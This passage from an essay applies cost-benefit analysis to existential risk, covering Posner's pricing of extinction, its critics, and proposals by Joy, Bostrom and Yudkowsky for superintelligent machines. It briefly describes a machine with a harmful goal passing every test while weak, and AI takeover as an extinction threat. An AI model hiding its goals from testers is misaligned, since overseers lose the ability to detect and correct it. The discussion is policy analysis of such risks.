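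Some estimates are harder to place in a table. Aird records that in 2019 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, guessed that failing to give machines the right goals would reduce the expected value of the future by about 10 per cent. He added, "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number." A 10 per cent loss of expected value is not the same as a 10 per cent chance of extinction.

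## What the risk was worth, and what to do about it

In *Catastrophe*, Posner tried to work out how much people should pay to avoid a disaster that might end the human race. He began with the disaster's expected cost, which is the loss it would cause multiplied by its probability. A precaution is worth taking if it reduces the expected cost by more than the precaution itself costs. Posner did this calculation for the four dangers he studied in detail, but not for robots.

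### The price of extinction

The accelerator is the clearest example. Posner put the loss from human extinction at $600 trillion and the chance that the Brookhaven machine would cause it at 1 in 10 million a year, which gives an expected cost of $60 million a year. He also guessed that the research was worth $250 million a year. Parson reports the rest of the calculation, which covers ten years of operation and discounts future sums by 3 per cent a year:

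1. Ten years of research are worth about $2.1 billion today.
2. The accelerator costs $1.7 billion, which leaves a gain of about $400 million.
3. Ten years of risk cost about $500 million today.
4. The accelerator therefore does about $100 million more harm than good, and nobody should run it.

Posner got $600 trillion by taking the 6 billion people then alive, doubling that number to allow for future generations, and valuing each life at $50,000.

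Posner reached the $50,000 by lowering economists' estimates of the value of a life, which are based on how much money people want in return for taking small risks. If a thousand people each want $7,000 to take a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, they receive $7 million in total and about one of them dies, so in this sense they value a life at $7 million. According to Stone, that was the average in the studies Posner used. He lowered it partly because the studies came from rich countries and partly because he thought people care disproportionately little about very small risks. For risks below 1 in a million, he cut the value of a life about a hundredfold.

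Posner's argument for the cut starts with Russian roulette, where the risk of death is 1 in 6. That is about 167 times the risk in the example above, but most people would want far more than 167 times $7,000 to play. The value of a life therefore seems to rise when the risk is large, and Posner thought that by analogy it might fall when the risk is tiny. Parson replied that the theories that predict the rise also predict a constant value for all risks below roughly 1 in 1,000. He added that people often exaggerate tiny risks if they find them strange or dreadful, as many would find a robot takeover.

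Parson has the stronger argument, but Posner used the $50,000 only to put a deliberately low price on the two least likely disasters. Any precaution that is worthwhile at that price would still be worthwhile if the disasters were priced higher.

The cut has strange results, though. Bailey (2005), in *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*, reported that Posner put the loss from an asteroid that killed 1.5 billion people at $3 quadrillion, five times the loss he assigned to the death of everyone. Parson confirms the figure. Posner valued each life at $2 million in this case because the British task force's odds for such an impact, 1 in 250,000, are above the cutoff. Bailey seems to have got the odds wrong, giving them as between 1 in 50 million and 1 in 100 million, which are roughly the odds for an asteroid large enough to kill nearly everybody.

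Mises Daily called the $600 trillion figure an unintentional reductio ad absurdum of Posner's kind of economics. But refusing to price lives doesn't make them infinitely valuable in practice. As Stone reports, Posner had argued in an earlier book that if a life had infinite value, people would want almost no fatal accidents, and they plainly won't pay what that would cost. The price represents what living people would give up to avoid the risk, and they can decide that beforehand. Stone misunderstood this in worrying that nobody would be left to bear the loss if everyone died at once.

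Doubling the population to allow for future generations is harder to defend. The physicist Adrian Kent estimated that 100 quadrillion people might live before the sun destroys the Earth. If each of them counts for $50,000, the accelerator's expected cost rises from $60 million to $500 trillion a year, more than ten times what the whole world then produced. Discounting future deaths lowers the expected cost. At 5 per cent a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths 500 years from now. Stone reports that Posner conceded it was unclear how much we should care about our remote descendants.

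### Working backwards from spending

When nobody knew the probability of a disaster, Posner calculated the probability implied by government spending. He divided the amount a government spent each year on preventing the disaster by the loss it would cause. If the government spends as much as the expected loss, the result is the probability it must be assuming. NASA spent about $3.9 million a year on tracking asteroids. Dividing that by a loss of $3 quadrillion gives 1 in 769 million, about 3,000 times lower than the task force's estimate, so Posner concluded that governments should spend more.

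He did the same for an attack with an engineered disease that would kill 100 million Americans. He put the loss at $1 quadrillion and current spending at $2 billion a year, which implies a chance of 1 in 500,000. He thought the real chance was much higher but didn't say how high. Bailey objected that Posner had counted only research aimed directly at such attacks. Spies, soldiers and medical researchers also make them less likely or less deadly, and Bailey guessed that counting their work would raise the implied chance to between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000.

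Parson found an arithmetic error in Posner's figure for global warming, which the book gave as 1 in 388,000 instead of 1 in 39,000. His more basic objection was that the best amount to spend depends on what the money achieves. The right amount is zero if nothing can prevent the disaster, however terrible, and if a cheap precaution removes the danger completely, there is no reason to spend more than it costs.

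Let E be yearly spending, P the yearly probability of disaster and L the loss. In a simple case, raising E by 1 per cent always lowers P by *a* per cent. Spending plus expected loss is then smallest when E = *a* × P × L. Posner's method assumes that *a* is 1. If it is 0.1, people should spend only a tenth of the expected loss.

### The same calculation for robots

The median guess in the 2008 Oxford survey was a 5 per cent chance that superintelligent machines would cause extinction by 2100. A constant annual risk of about 0.056 per cent would produce that chance over 92 years. If extinction is valued as a loss of $600 trillion, the expected cost is roughly $330 billion a year. This calculation is an illustration, and Posner never made it.

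In *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, Posner (2006) insisted that the yearly cost of protection "must be matched with annual, not total, expected costs". His example was a tsunami that kills 250,000 people once a century, which he treated as 2,500 deaths a year. Multiplying $600 trillion by the full 5 per cent, instead of the yearly risk, would give $30 trillion and exaggerate the case for this year's spending about ninetyfold.

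But Posner's own rule puts the cost of extinction here much higher than $600 trillion. A chance of 0.056 per cent a year is more than 500 times his cutoff of 1 in a million, so each life should count for $2 million, as it did for the asteroid. Extinction then costs $24 quadrillion, and the expected cost is about $13 trillion a year, roughly a fifth of world output in 2008.

| Chance of extinction by 2100 | Chance per year | Yearly cost at $600 trillion | Yearly cost at $24 quadrillion |
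|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 1,800 | $330 billion | $13 trillion |
| 0.1% | 1 in 92,000 | $6.5 billion | $260 billion |
| 0.01% | 1 in 920,000 | $650 million | $26 billion |
| 0.001% | 1 in 9.2 million | $65 million | $2.6 billion |

Only the bottom row is below the cutoff. Under Posner's rule, a tenfold reduction in the chance, from 0.01 to 0.001 per cent, therefore lowers the expected cost four-hundredfold, from $26 billion to $65 million a year.

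Since Posner gave no probability for robots and nobody had data to estimate one from, a reader could defend any row in the table.

Spreading the risk evenly over time is also unrealistic, since no machine in 2008 could have exterminated humanity. If the danger began in 2050, discounting at 3 per cent a year would reduce a dollar of loss in that year to about 29 cents in 2008. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty about the probability.

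Working backwards from spending doesn't help much either. Suppose, to make up a figure, that the world spent $1 million a year on keeping superintelligent machines safe. At $600 trillion, this implies a chance of 1 in 600 million, which almost anyone who took the danger seriously would call too low. But if ordinary work on making software reliable also counts, the total might be $6 billion and the implied chance 1 in 100,000. Nobody could say which spending to count, because nobody knew what would make such a machine safe.

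The accelerator was also easier to give up. Closing it would have meant losing some knowledge of physics, whereas a ban on intelligent machines might mean losing cures for diseases and a great deal of wealth. Posner's partial answer, by Parson's account, was that people in rich countries gain little happiness from consuming more, so extra wealth rarely justifies extra risk of catastrophe. This may be true of consumer goods such as televisions, but it is much less convincing for medicine, or for people who are still poor.

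### Whether rough numbers are better than none

Rosen objected mainly to the inputs. Posner himself called the $600 trillion and the 1 in 10 million "arbitrary". After his elaborate calculations, Posner suggested that Congress could simply be told that closing the accelerator would remove a 1 in 10 million chance of destroying the world, and what benefits would be lost. Rosen asked what the calculations had been for, and thought that such disputes should be settled by politicians because they are about values.

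The inputs were unstable. According to Parson, Posner chose 1 in 10 million as a figure between the upper limits from the teams at Brookhaven and CERN, but he used an early draft of the Brookhaven study. That team later changed its limit from 1 in 5 million to 1 in 500,000. The accelerator's expected cost is $1.2 billion a year using the revised limit and $1.2 million using CERN's. The value of the research mattered just as much. If it was worth $200 million a year instead of $250 million, the accelerator lost money even without counting the risk of extinction.

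Parson called the framework "a sketch so rough as to be nearly useless" and complained that Posner kept abandoning it. Posner never used the alternatives to ordinary discounting that he described, and for bioterrorism he relied on his own judgement that people exaggerate the harm of restricting civil liberties. According to the Center for Effective Government's *Cost-benefit has its limits* (2005), the law professor Lisa Heinzerling thought the book undermined itself. She wrote that it could be split into a very fine book on catastrophic risks and the limits of cost-benefit analysis, and a disappointing one that clung to that method.

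Posner argued in his defence that even arbitrary figures can improve a decision. He thought it would be foolish to choose expensive precautions without attempting a calculation, though he didn't want the calculation to make the decision by itself. Parson partly agreed, because the exercise at least makes people ask what an accelerator is for. Rosen reasoned similarly when he praised critics of a plan to screen American air travellers for terrorists. Even if the system were wrong about only 1 per cent of 300 million travellers, it would accuse 3 million innocent people.

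Rough numbers are enough to make a decision when every plausible value leads to the same choice. That is true for asteroids, where the estimated chance and the implied one differ by a factor of 3,000, but not for the accelerator, where reasonable inputs lead to opposite conclusions. For robots, rough numbers could justify spending a few million dollars to learn more, since even the smallest figure in the table is $65 million a year. They couldn't be used to decide whether anybody should stop building intelligent machines.

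Parson also doubted that people could settle choices about what kind of society they want by putting a price on them. He thought cost-benefit analysis suited asteroids, where everyone agrees on the goal, better than accelerators, where some people value exploration and others restraint. Robots raise both kinds of question. Nobody wants a machine that kills people by mistake, but de Garis's Cosmists and Terrans would disagree about building artilects even if they agreed on every probability.

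### Courts and review boards

Posner proposed new institutions to slow dangerous technology. As Rosen describes them, a "science court" of experts would review dangerous government research, and a federal board would forbid any research that posed an "undue risk" to human survival. Bostrom made a similar but weaker proposal for a public watchdog that could commission advance reviews of hazardous physics experiments. He pointed out that such reviews often depended on the integrity of scientists who wanted the experiments to go ahead.

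Rosen thought few of Posner's proposals had a realistic chance of adoption in America. Posner had also seen the difficulty. According to Resources for the Future, he told a Washington audience that a one-in-many-millions chance of destroying the world was not enough to stop the government spending $750 million a year on particle physics. Fischhoff raised another problem in Issues in Science and Technology, noting that a cynic would expect scientists to favour courts where they judge their own disputes by their own methods.

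The main objection in the case of robots is that the proposed institutions aren't suited to the danger. A court for government projects wouldn't cover the companies that build most intelligent machines. A board with power over companies would still have to decide which risks were "undue", and for that it would need to know their probability, which nobody did. It would also have no power abroad.

### Joy's relinquishment

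Joy wanted to go much further and have everyone give up the most dangerous technologies and the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. He reached this view by ruling out the alternatives. One was to escape into space, but most people would stay behind, and the danger might follow those who left. Another was to build shields. The nanotechnologist Eric Drexler had suggested a kind of immune system for the living world, made of tiny machines that would destroy any dangerous replicators. Joy feared it might attack the living world itself, and thought shields against robots would be at least as dangerous as the robots.

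His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. The reasoning was that such weapons are very hard to invent but easy to copy, so a country that develops them arms its future enemies. Treaties against biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993 extended the ban. Software is even easier to copy than a germ, so this part of the comparison fits intelligent machines well.

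The rest of the comparison with biological weapons works less well. Generals could give up those weapons because they had little use for them, whereas companies expect to make fortunes from robotics. Even with biological weapons, the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then secretly broke it on a huge scale.

Joy knew that compliance would be hard to check. Atomic tests are easy to detect, and military work on nuclear weapons was reasonably distinct from commercial work on nuclear power. Robotics has no such division, so inspectors would have to look inside ordinary businesses and computer networks on an unprecedented scale. Joy expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and suggested new protections for trade secrets. He also wanted scientists to take something like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations even if they would suffer greatly for it.

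Bostrom thought a ban would fail. If a technology is feasible and valuable, he argued, some countries or companies will ignore the ban. An imperfect ban is good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, since a little cheating does only a little harm. With something that copies itself, "even a single breach could be terminal". This is a strong objection to relying on a ban for ever, but an imperfect ban might still delay a technology for years, which could be valuable if people used the time to prepare.

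### Bostrom's ordering of technologies

Bostrom's alternative was "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. Even if people can't prevent an invention, they may be able to influence what comes first. For example, vaccines and sensors should arrive before engineered diseases, and defences against nanotechnology weapons should be working before many governments can make the weapons.

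Bostrom accepted that controlling a dangerous technology might require force. In his example, a laboratory has developed advanced nanotechnology, and designs for a replicator that could destroy the living world are already on the internet. Responsible countries agree to strict controls, but one country refuses. Bostrom argued that if persuasion failed, the others should be ready to attack that country, using no more force than necessary and perhaps compensating its people afterwards. De Garis's Terrans could use the same argument to justify killing the Cosmists. Anybody who accepts the argument needs to be very sure about the danger, and a mistaken attack on a nuclear power could cause a catastrophe.

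The main objection to Bostrom's principle is that people have to know which technologies are protective. His wish to have superintelligence early, for example, rested partly on the claim that we would have to face its dangers "at some point no matter what". But how dangerous it is depends on how well its makers understand what they are doing. If they need thirty years to learn how to choose its goals and have only ten, getting it early would be a disaster. The principle seems to work better within artificial intelligence than for the field as a whole, because it matters most that people learn to control such machines before they learn to build them.

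Bostrom also recommended more surveillance to help governments enforce the rules, though it would equally help the repressive world government that he listed among his existential disasters.

### Yudkowsky's research programme

Yudkowsky wanted researchers to work out how to give a machine safe goals before anyone could build a superintelligent one. Relinquishment fails if one group cheats, but a single competent team could do this research without anyone's permission. Careless builders might also adopt the results, since hardly anyone wants a machine that would kill them.

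It would also be cheap. Given the survey's 5 per cent risk and Posner's $600 trillion loss, a research programme that cost $10 million a year would be worth the money if it reduced the danger by one part in 33,000. This is the comparison Parson asked for, between the cost of a particular measure and the loss it prevents. But nobody can measure a reduction that small. The same calculation would justify almost any project whose supporters claimed a tiny chance of saving the world, including one that made things worse by helping people build powerful machines sooner.

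The main objection to Yudkowsky's remedy is that its success is hard to check, because a machine with a harmful goal could pass every test while it was weak. Even a correct method would help only if the team that built the first superintelligence knew about it and used it, and a research programme cannot guarantee that. The remedy may therefore need some of the delay that Posner and Joy wanted.

### The calculation in 2026

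Posner hoped that putting a price on extinction would make governments take it seriously. An Australian government minister, the economist Andrew Leigh, did take it seriously in a May 2026 lecture, published by the Australian Treasury as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). The lecture used artificial intelligence and bioterrorism as its main examples and drew on work by the economist Charles Jones, who multiplied the usual monetary value of a life by the number of people alive and a modest chance of catastrophe. In some versions of Jones's model, it is worth spending 1 per cent of GDP every year to reduce the danger from artificial intelligence, even if future generations count for nothing. In his main version, the figure is more than 8 per cent.

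These figures don't depend on two of Posner's weakest assumptions, the cut in the value of a life and the doubled population. But the answer still depends heavily on the model. The lecture cites another model in which, under some assumptions, people would rather not develop the technology at all. Efforts to prevent different catastrophes also compete for the same money. An American Economic Association article on later research argues that governments should consider all potential sources of catastrophe at once, whereas cost-benefit analyses usually take them one at a time, as Posner did.

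Leigh was mainly interested in why societies spend so little on a danger that seems to justify spending so much, and he did not advocate any single policy. In his model, the chance of extinction rises with the stock of dangerous capabilities and falls with the stock of defences. Companies profit from new capabilities, but much of the benefit of a defence goes to their rivals, to other countries and to people who aren't born yet. Left to itself, the market therefore tends to develop dangerous capabilities before defences, the reverse of the order Bostrom recommended, and each government has a reason to wait for others to pay for the defences.

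The record on disease supports him. In 2002 Bostrom had recommended better monitoring of epidemics, stockpiles of medicine and quarantine rehearsals, none of which requires anyone to give up a profitable technology. SARS, swine flu, MERS, Ebola and Zika were then repeated warnings, as noted in the Australian Treasury lecture, yet many rich countries still lacked protective equipment and tests when COVID-19 arrived in early 2020. Superintelligent machines might give no such warning, and the companies building them would lose much more from a delay than anyone would have lost by buying masks.
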